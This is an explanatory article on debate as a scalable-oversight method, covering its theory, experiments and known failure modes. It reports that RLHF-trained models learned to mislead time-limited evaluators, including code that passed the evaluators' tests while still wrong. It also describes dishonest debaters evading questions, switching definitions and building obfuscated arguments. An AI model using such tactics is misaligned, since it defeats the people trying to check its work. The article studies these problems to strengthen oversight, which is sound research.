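# Debate and Adversarial Critique: How a Limited Human Judge Can Check the Claims of Stronger AI Systems

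## The problem and the basic game

In AI safety research, debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisor to evaluate directly. One system, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it. A second system, the critic, tries to refute it. A judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and decides who won, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers also call the proposer the prover, Alice or debater A, and the critic the estimator, Bob or debater B.

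### Where human ratings fail

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, the developers fit a second model to predict those ratings, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the first model until its outputs get high predicted ratings. Rating a task is easier than demonstrating it, so someone who could never steer a robot through a backflip can still tell whether it did one. But the procedure reinforces whatever the raters approve of, and their approval tracks correctness only as long as they can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, a wrong answer that looks right gets the same reward as a right one, and a wrong answer that reads better gets a higher reward.

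Some AI outputs are hard to judge because they are so long. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes a system that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that one such contract does what the client wanted, and training requires many ratings.

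Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when raters cannot reliably judge a model's answers, using models that are small by later standards. They gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program, and compared the verdicts before and after the model went through RLHF. Approval rose 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. In one of the story set-ups, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. In the programming set-up, evaluators tended to try a couple of simple test cases, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. The trained model then produced programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were still partly wrong. The evaluators might have caught more errors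 with more time, so Wen and colleagues showed the effect for people who lack time, which is only a stand-in for people who lack ability.

More ratings of the same kind would not obviously help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is more hopeful. It suggests that the intended behaviour may be the simplest pattern that fits most of the feedback, in which case a capable model could learn that pattern and ignore some of the raters' errors. Earlier experiments, in which strong models learned from weaker ones and corrected some of their mistakes, lend this some support. However, unsystematic errors are easier to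 average away, while an error that all raters share appears in the feedback as part of the intended behaviour. Debate aims to improve the ratings themselves.

### The game of 2018

An obvious first improvement is to give the rater a critic, a second system trained to find flaws in contracts. It could point to a few lines, and the rater could decide whether they defeat the client's purpose. But the critic may also make a mistake too subtle for the rater to notice, so its criticism needs a critic too, and so on. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by continuing this process, with two systems answering each other until the rater has enough information to decide.

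In the simplest version of debate, two debaters receive a question q. They state answers a₀ and a₁, which may be the same, then take turns making short statements s₀, s₁, and so on up to a fixed limit. The judge sees the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner under an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." If the question concerns something too large to read, such as a long document or a huge image, the debaters may reveal small pieces of it, because arguing about a fact is not useful if it is never revealed. The pieces must be genuine.

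One example is the question of where to go on vacation. The proposer answers "Alaska". The judge cannot consider every destination but can compare two, so the critic only has to name a better one, and says "Bali". The proposer replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the critic replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali before being reminded of the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

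A debate over Alaska and Bali covers only a small part of what could be said. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, each picks the branch that serves it best, so the outcome of that one path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a judge with limited computing power can settle very large questions this way. A proposer who responds to the Bali suggestion by switching from Alaska to Hawaii loses, because Bali was a sufficient objection to Alaska. People would welcome such a change of mind in conversation, but debate penalises it in order to train systems to open with the best answer they can find.

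The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered and rejected rewarding both debaters when both are honest. Without an independent measure of honesty, two debaters with a shared reward could gain by agreeing on the same consistent falsehood. Under a zero-sum reward, each debater gains by exposing the other's falsehoods. The game doesn't force anyone to lie, since both sides may defend the same answer and compete to explain it better.

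Many experiments depart from the proposal at this point. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on work at New York University and Anthropic, describes debates in which the organisers assign each debater one of two answers. If the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A receives a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one. A listener objected that people seeking the truth usually rely on something more like peer review, where authors argue for what they believe. Bowman answered that this works because we trust the authors to mean what they argue, and that we should not assume the same of language models. He compared their position to a criminal trial, in which everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. Assigning sides also ensures that someone argues for the false answer every time, so if the honest side wins regularly,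 honesty was the better strategy in that setting.

Irving and colleagues intended the debaters to learn by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. This technique produced superhuman Go programs. A Go novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but can watch a second copy answer it, follow the game to its end and count the score. Using the same network on both sides also keeps the debaters about equal in strength. A much stronger proposer might tell lies that the critic could not refute. After training, the developers can use the opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

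### The central hope

Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A proposer who defends a falsehood has to answer every challenge the critic raises, while the critic needs to find only one flaw. If so, a proposer who opens with a false claim should expect to lose, and honesty is the best strategy.

"AI Safety via Debate" presents this as a hypothesis and treats whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. The paper lists three further hopes if the hypothesis is true: that in every equilibrium of the game both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training methods can find such an equilibrium and stay near it, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

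The claim could fail because of the judge. If a false statement matches what the judge already believes, the critic's best argument may not change the judge's mind. The claim could also fail because of the debaters, most seriously when an argument contains a flaw that neither of them can find. Seven years after the proposal, Shah and colleagues still listed the claim as a key requirement for debate and described the question of whether it holds as a major focus of current work.

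### A disputed code change

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to present practice. The proposer is a software-engineering system that has written a large pull request, a set of proposed changes to an existing program. An expert could fully review one pull request this size, but not every one that training requires, so a critic acts as the code reviewer.

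The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step on that input to argue that the value is right. The critic then disputes a single step of the trace, a call to a library (a package of ready-made code), and claims that the library function does not behave as the proposer described. The proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version of the library from the one in the production environment, where the program runs.

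At this point the judge can look up which version is in production. The claim about the version is the final narrow claim, meaning the one the judge checks directly instead of splitting further. The judge has not read the pull request and may be unable to follow most of it.

How much the judge can learn from the verdict about the rest of the code depends on the critic. If the version turns out to be the documented one, the proposer wins, but this is good evidence for the pull request only if the critic attacked the most promising weakness it could find. The debaters also agreed on every step of the trace except one, and if both had been wrong about another step, the judge would not have learned of it from the debate.

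### Three other ways to get a verdict

In direct judgment, the judge reads the pull request and rates it. Ordinary RLHF works this way. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge who evaluates an answer in isolation has only that answer to go on, whereas a debate also shows the judge the problems an opponent can find in it.

In consultancy, a single system argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but no critic replies. Experimenters often assign the consultant the wrong answer and reward it only if the judge accepts that answer. Bowman and his collaborators used consultancy as a baseline for debate, because the difference between the two conditions shows what the opponent adds. With a consultant, the judge has to think of every awkward question alone. In the code example, a person unfamiliar with the code would not think to ask which library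 version is in production. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position, so the baseline is also a fair description of everyday use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges improved on their prior beliefs after a debate but not after a consultancy.

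"Debate" can also refer to a different practice, in which several models discuss a question, revise their answers and then vote. The vote replaces a separate judge, and no model gains by showing that another is wrong. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this consensus can reinforce a wrong answer that was dominant at the start, because it provides no independent evidence of correctness. If five models had all learned from the outdated library documentation, they would probably vote for the faulty function. A critic in the sense used here would be rewarded for showing that they were wrong.

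### What a guarantee would have to say

Theorists describe a good debate protocol as complete and sound, terms from the study of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. A protocol is complete if an honest proposer with a correct answer can win, and sound if an honest critic can defeat a wrong answer. It needs both properties, because a judge could achieve soundness alone by rejecting every pull request, or completeness alone by accepting every one.

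*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) quantifies the two conditions using a probability c above one half and a probability s below it. If the claim is true, the honest proposer must get it accepted with probability at least c, whatever the critic does. If the claim is false, the honest critic must keep the probability of acceptance to at most s, whatever the proposer does. The honest side must do this within a set time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

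Both conditions guarantee that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that training will find it. To study what training will find, theorists use the concept of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Training that pushes each debater toward a higher reward should, if it settles anywhere, settle near an equilibrium. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count a protocol as successful if the proposer answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the game. They use Stackelberg equilibria, in which the proposer commits to a strategy first and the critic then chooses the best reply.

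These proofs model the judge as a human-judgment oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. Here it stands for a person answering a small question, such as whether a particular library version is in production. During the game, the debaters rely on what they have learned about how people judge. Only the verifier, the procedure that applies the rules and determines the outcome, queries an actual person, so the number of queries measures how much human work a debate requires.

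The black box is also the reason there are two debaters. Some of the best-known theorems about interactive proofs show that a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover, but they need a mathematically exact definition of the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that those theorems become false once the computation may consult a black box, and they made efficient checking possible again by having provers compete.

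Formal analyses of debate assume an idealised judge. Zhang and colleagues note that these analyses treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct, so they cannot represent a judge who makes a mistake, such as misreading a version number. Bowkis and colleagues object that, in research, some of the small questions will remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree.

The mathematics of competing provers is much older than its use in AI. In 1981 Chandra and colleagues studied alternating machines, whose computations resemble a game in which one player looks for a move that leads to "yes" and the other for a move that leads to "no". In 1997 Feige and Kilian analysed two all-powerful provers who argue opposite sides before an efficient verifier. In 2013 Canetti and colleagues applied a similar idea to refereed delegation of computation, where a client gives the same job to several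 untrusted servers and has them dispute any difference in their results. The referee in all this work is an algorithm, which carries out each check exactly as written. Irving and colleagues replaced the algorithm with a person and used the person's verdict as a training reward.

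## How a large dispute is narrowed to one checkable point

In the code-review example, the dispute moved from a whole pull request to one function, then to one step of a trace, then to a version number. Theorists describe this narrowing as a recursion, in which the debaters repeat the same move on smaller and smaller claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version. Everyone first agrees on a rule for combining answers. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and states an answer for each. The critic picks one sub-claim to dispute, and the proposer then splits that one. After an agreed number of rounds, the judge checks the remaining claim, and the result decides the debate.

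The simplest rule is that a claim is true if all its sub-claims are true. Li and colleagues also consider a majority rule, under which a modelling assumption in a social-science paper might count as justified if most published papers in the area support it. Any rule must give the right answer for the claim when given the right answers for its sub-claims.

That requirement is enough to expose a false claim. The proposer's stated answers must combine to support its claim, or it has contradicted itself and loses at once. If the claim is false, the right answers would combine to refute it, so at least one stated answer must be wrong. The critic picks that one, and the same reasoning applies in the next round, so each round leaves a smaller claim that is still false. An honest proposer with a true claim states only right answers, so the critic has nothing false to pick.

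If every claim splits into ten parts and the debate lasts six rounds, the judge checks one of a million possible final claims.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the recursion by counting prime numbers. Suppose the proposer claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Asked to split the count, it claims four primes below 8, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15. The critic disputes the second figure, so the proposer splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The critic again disputes the second figure, and the proposer claims one prime among 12 and 13 and one among 14 and 15. The critic disputes the last pair, and the proposer has to say which of the two is prime. If it says 15, the judge only has to check a few additions and notice that 15 is three times five. If the upper limit were hundreds of digits long, nobody could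 carry out the full count, but the debate would take only one round for each binary digit of the limit.

### A computation of 1,024 steps

The same halving works on any process that runs in a fixed order. Suppose a program runs for 1,024 steps, and the debaters agree about the contents of its memory at the start but disagree about them at the end. The proposer made a mistake at step 700 and calculated correctly from the wrong memory after that. In each round, the proposer states the contents of the memory at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and the critic, which has run the program itself, names the half that contains the mistake.

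| Round | Proposer states the memory after step | Stated memory is | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | right | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | wrong | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | right | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | wrong | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | right | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | right | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | right | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | wrong | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | right | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | right | 700 |

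After ten rounds, the debaters agree on the memory after step 699 but disagree on it after step 700. The judge runs step 700 and sees who is right.

A proposer that lies deliberately cannot make both halves correct by inventing a midpoint, because the disputed stretch always begins with a correct memory state and ends with an incorrect one. If the stated midpoint is wrong, the first half contains an error, and if it is right, the second half does. The critic therefore always has a faulty half to name, provided it can tell which half that is. Doubling the length of the program adds only one round, so a program of about a million steps takes 20 rounds.

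Computer scientists already use this procedure to settle disputes between machines. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes a version for blockchains, which are shared ledgers where many computers have to repeat each computation. The parties so run a long computation elsewhere, and if they disagree about the result, the blockchain guides them through a binary search to the first step on which they differ. At each midpoint, they send only a hash of the memory, a short fingerprint computed so that nobody can feasibly find two memories with the same one. The blockchain then simulates the disputed step. Its work grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, while the parties' work grows at least in proportion to that number.

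*Refereed delegation of computation* describes a prototype called Quin, which applied the idea to Windows programs on live cloud servers. The blockchain network Arbitrum now uses a dispute protocol of this kind, in which validators split their claims until one step of execution remains (*How BoLD bisection works*). *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three leading blockchain systems that rely on disputes over claimed results secured over $30 billion in February 2025. Each party puts down a deposit and the losers forfeit theirs, which gives the parties much the same incentive as a zero-sum reward in debate.

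So the narrowing itself works in practice when every step has an exact definition and the referee is a program.

### What a judge can decide in principle

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, to find out how much such a game could settle. The number of steps H takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough definition of what is feasible. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps is usually impractical for an input of even a few hundred bits. The yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve alone form the class P.

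A second class, NP, contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Filling in a large Sudoku grid may take a very long search, but checking a completed grid is easy. A judge who hears a single unopposed argument can decide problems in NP. The arguer may be far more capable than the judge, but the judge must be able to check the whole argument.

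PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a program can try every possible proof in turn, reusing the same memory for each. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved this. Irving and colleagues give examples of PSPACE problems: simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and counting an exponentially large collection of objects.

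The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate of polynomial length, gives the right answer. The link between debates and these classes is a matter of logical notation. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If q is the question and H returns 1 for "yes", then a single argument x can succeed when

∃x H(q, x) = 1.

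If a critic may reply with y, the proposer needs an argument that survives every reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

In the vacation example, x is the proposed destination and y is the critic's rival destination. The proposer can win if there is a destination that the judge prefers to every alternative. Each further reply from the proposer adds an ∃, and each further objection from the critic adds a ∀. The order of moves matters. Suppose each debater names 0 or 1, and the proposer wins if the numbers match. The proposer always loses when moving first, because the critic names the other number, but always wins when moving second.

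As far as anyone knows, each extra move lets the judge decide a wider class of questions. The classes for fixed numbers of moves form the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE. These results date from the 1970s. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits the result for fixed lengths to Stockmeyer and Wrathall, and the PSPACE result to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976.

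The 1,024-step example contains most of the proof. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it repeats a state and loops forever. A dispute about its result therefore covers at most 2ᵐ steps, and m rounds of halving reduce it to one. Each midpoint the proposer states is m bits long, so the judge reads a polynomial amount and runs a single step. Each round has the form of two quantifiers: there is a midpoint such that, for either half, the claim about that half is true. Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a program can work out the result of optimal play by exploring the possible debates one at a time, keeping only the current one in memory.

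Drucker recounts Shamir's later proof that a single prover, without a critic, can also extend what a judge can check from NP to PSPACE, if the prover has to respond to random messages. The proof applies only to exactly defined problems.

Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect any practical learning algorithm to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take from it that the judge need not be the bottleneck. In principle, the limits would be the models' capacity and the developers' ability to train them.

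### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The same 2018 paper contains one small experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and the experimenters assigned one the true digit to claim and the other a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, who saw only four pixels in total, or six in a second version. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them.

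The researchers trained the judge, a neural network, to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, then left it unchanged. It identified 48.2% of digits correctly from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. In each debate, the judge used the revealed pixels to score all ten digits, and the debater whose digit scored higher won.

The debaters were search programs rather than trained networks. They chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of a game before each move. They ran 10,000 trials per move and could consult the judge itself in every trial. The researchers did this to approximate the best possible play.

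| Pixels shown | Judge on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar may change its claim | Honest side wins, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

These figures average over who moved first. Moving second helped, since the second player chose the last pixel. With four pixels and a liar that could change its claim, the honest player won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second.

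The requirement to commit made the largest difference, because it forced the liar to defend one digit throughout. Without it, the liar won whenever the judge's best guess was any wrong digit, so it could start by suggesting an 8 and finish with a 3. Even with the requirement, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar its best result. Irving and colleagues connect this to the theory. A debater that declares its argument in advance leaves the other side fewer arguments to answer, just as the proposer in the 1,024-step dispute has to state a midpoint before the critic picks a half.

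The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 could pass for an 8, for example. The debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have a line.

The experiment showed only that an honest debater usually convinced a weak judge when play was near-optimal and nobody could fake evidence. It did not test whether debaters could learn to play this way, and it compared debate only with showing the judge random pixels. An honest adviser choosing all six pixels with no opponent might have done as well or better. Researchers have since studied debates in ordinary language, with people or language models as judges.

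Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs. Two players saw a picture of a cat or a dog, argued about it, and could each reveal one pixel to the judge. In one example, the honest player says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the argument goes on until it depends on a single pixel, which the honest player reveals. Being able to reveal one pixel also helps the judge trust claims about other pixels, because a player who hears a false claim about a colour can expose it, and a player who leaves the claim alone effectively admits that it is true. In informal games the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie, but they ran no formal study.

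### How much of the debate the judge has to read

The PSPACE theorem allows the judge a polynomial amount of reading, which could still be far too much for a person. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to decide correctly when the honest side plays its best, whatever the other side does. This measure counts the bits the judge reads from the question or the transcript, but not the transcript's total length. The judge can decide where to look next based on what it has read so far.

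Their method replaces the rounds of halving with one long written record. Suppose the computation is a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate. The critic either accepts the record or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its stated output and its two inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates. With 1,024 gates, that is ten bits to name the gate and three to check it.

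The main result comes from applying this trick to the judge's own computation. In an ordinary debate about a PSPACE problem, the judge runs a polynomial-time computation on the transcript. The proposer can write out that computation too, and the critic can point to a mistake in it, so the judge no longer has to run it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems debate can decide when the judge reads so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger version of PSPACE in which the judge also receives a fixed advice text for each input length.

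No protocol can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the question. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different positions across all possible debates. Changing a bit the judge can never reach cannot change the verdict, so all n bits of the question must be within reach, which requires reading at least about log₂ n bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that letting the judge choose positions at random saves at most a few bits.

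An older result seems to go further. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagine a voter too busy to follow a debate between two candidates. They proved that the voter could identify the winner almost certainly from a few randomly chosen "sound bites", and that for any problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the voter reads need not grow with the size of the problem. However, that number doesn't include reading the question itself, and the candidates have to write in an error-correcting code that spreads each statement over many positions. This is reasonable to ask of a computer, but it would make the debate unreadable for a person.

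The number of bits the judge needs under the guarantee proved by Brown-Cohen and colleagues rises with the size of the circuit, and so with the difficulty of the problem. The number is still tiny, at about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and about 43 for one with a million million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that, for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided," but 20 is log₂ of a million, which is the minimum.

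A bit also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of human time. Most of the 23 bits are used to locate the gate the judge must check, and checking a single gate takes a moment. The equivalent in a legal contract might be one clause, which could take a lawyer an hour to understand. The proof also requires that everyone knows the exact function being computed. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human value judgments as an open problem. Their other open problems include debaters of limited power, judges whose workings the debaters cannot inspect, and whether debates between real language models would need as few queries as the theory predicts. The result does show that the amount a judge has to read is not a fundamental obstacle to debate.

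### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues point out that the 2018 protocol assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. This hardly matters in the 1,024-step dispute, because both sides can run the program. But a program with only 100 bits of memory can run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The debate would last just 100 rounds, but an honest proposer would have to begin by stating the contents of the memory after 2⁹⁹ steps. Running the program that far would take about 20,000 years at a billion billion steps per second. The theorem limits only the judge's work, so the honest side may be unable to find the true midpoint or to tell which half of a false argument contains the flaw.

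The halving procedure also needs every step to have a single correct result, so it can fail when the process involves chance. Irving and colleagues give the example of a dishonest proposer who describes 1,024 coin tosses that all came up heads. The critic can challenge any one toss, but a single coin landing heads isn't suspicious. Irving and colleagues say that fixing all the random numbers in advance would restore the theorem, but they doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, and they leave the problem open.

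The judge in the theorem is an algorithm that never makes a mistake, so the final check is always right. This matters because the whole verdict depends on one point, whereas a judge who misunderstands one point in an ordinary argument still has the others to go on. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater claims that a certain lemma contains the first mistake, which commits that debater to accepting everything before it. The debate could end with three statements that both sides accept and a fourth that one side denies. A careful person could see that the fourth follows from the other three without knowing what the words mean. But Irving and colleagues also ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw.

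The theorem assumes optimal play. If a critic picks the correct half 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten rounds of the 1,024-step dispute right about 90% of the time. Over 100 rounds, that falls to about 37%, and a false claim would usually survive. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to optimal play would sometimes miss arguments but would not try to mislead the judge, though they called this hope "far from a solid argument."

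## Evasive answers and flaws that neither side can find

In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI began to test debate using human experts in place of the AI systems and human judges who knew less about the subject than the debaters. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) covers the first six months of this work, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) covers what followed. The researchers found a series of tricks that let dishonest debaters win, and changed the rules to stop most of them. They could not stop the last one, in which a debater builds an argument so large that neither side can find its flaw.

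### Debates about physics puzzles

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of physics but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They chose such a high target because, in theory, the honest debater should have a systematic advantage, and a small improvement over a baseline would not show that.

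The first debates worked poorly. The debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers judged the debates, often in a hurry. The team then switched to very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

Dishonest debaters avoided the weak parts of their arguments. They ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or answered with questions of their own. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what "varying" meant and then demanded an explanation of something else. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered, and many debates turned into two people repeating their best points.

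The researchers responded with rules that forced the debate to narrow. Each debater made two to four short claims, and the opponent objected to some of them. The next round dealt only with one disputed objection, so a debater could no longer change the subject. The judge decided the debate based on the final round.

A smaller loophole let a dishonest debater make claims that were all true but gave a false impression together. The researchers closed it by letting the opponent dispute the overall impression as if it were another claim. The problem has since turned up in debates between language models. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a small model judged debates about fictional countries and could check a few of the facts. The dishonest side won 18.6% of debates when the judge checked nothing and 26.1% when it could check two facts, mostly because the judge confirmed a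 true but irrelevant claim and then sided with whoever had made it.

The debaters also needed a rule for stating probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. In 98 cases out of 100, a debater who says 99.99% will look more accurate than one who says 98%. The researchers therefore scored the debaters with a formula that penalizes confident errors so heavily that the honest answer, 98%, scores better on average.

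### Words that change their meaning

The stricter format also made it more useful for a dishonest debater to delay choosing a definition until after seeing the challenge. Each debater had only 250 characters for an argument, which is rarely enough to define an unfamiliar concept.

Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill, because the ice is only taking the place of the air. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. Each half of the argument is true under one definition, and the debate goes on to examine only one half.

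The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this often failed because the debater had only 250 characters and the judge found the physics confusing. The judge also could not penalize every vague statement, because honest debaters had the same limit and were also vague.

The fix was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has not seen the rest of the debate, and quote its answer to the judge.

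Suppose a proposer claims that an online shop's server can handle five million orders a day by processing them one at a time. The proposer gives two reasons: the server completes a request in ten milliseconds, and at that speed it can process five million orders in a day. "Request" could mean a complete order or a single database lookup. A lookup takes ten milliseconds, but each order needs 50 lookups, so the server can handle only about 170,000 orders a day.

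The proposer wins whichever reason the critic disputes, because the judge sees only one dispute. If the critic disputes the first reason, the proposer says it meant a lookup, and the judge confirms the ten milliseconds. If the critic disputes the second, the proposer says it meant a complete order, and the judge confirms that five million times ten milliseconds is about 14 hours.

With cross-examination, the critic first asks a saved copy of the proposer what "request" means. The copy has to answer without knowing which reason the critic will dispute, so it can't choose a definition to evade the challenge, as the proposer did. If it says "a lookup", the critic disputes the second reason, and if it says "a complete order", the critic disputes the first. The critic can quote the answer if the proposer later changes the definition. The copy might answer at random to avoid committing to either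 definition, but then the critic can ask several copies the same question and show the judge two conflicting answers.

Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers had to approximate. If an answer surprised the other side, the debate could return to the point where the disputed term first appeared, and that side could choose its moves again. The researchers also devised a version in which a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question.

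Cross-examination also strengthens debate in theory. In the halving game from the previous section, if the program's memory is too large for the judge to read, the proposer can only describe each midpoint vaguely, and can then adapt the description to whichever half the critic picks. With cross-examination, the critic can ask copies of the proposer for individual bits of the memory and hold the proposer to their answers. For debaters with unlimited computing power, this extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

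Barnes and colleagues worried that a copy might refuse to give any definite answer, although the critic could then quote the refusal. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, so training might never settle. A dishonest debater would want its copies to give matching answers that its opponent couldn't predict, but the opponent is another copy of the same model and can predict whatever those copies would agree on.

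### Arguments too large to check

Cross-examination helps when the critic could find the flaw if the proposer stated its argument precisely. One of the physics debates, about how far water squirts from two pipes, went wrong for a different reason. Barnes, who was arguing both sides, was confident that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. For the dishonest side, she argued that one pipe had the higher pressure and would squirt further, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. On the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not say which step was at fault.

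She could have answered with the perpetual-motion argument, but then the judge would have had to weigh one whole argument against another, which debate is supposed to avoid.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that it contains a flaw but neither can find the flaw with feasible effort. Such arguments cannot arise in the setting of the 2018 theorem, because its debaters have unlimited computing power and can find any flaw.

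Prime numbers provide an example. A computer can quickly find out whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime without finding any factors. One simple test divides 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n. If n is an odd prime, the remainder is always 1. For n = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't show that it is 7 times 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and is reliable even for enormous numbers. Finding the factors of such a number is far harder. Nobody knows a fast method for ordinary computers, and the security of the RSA encryption system depends on this.

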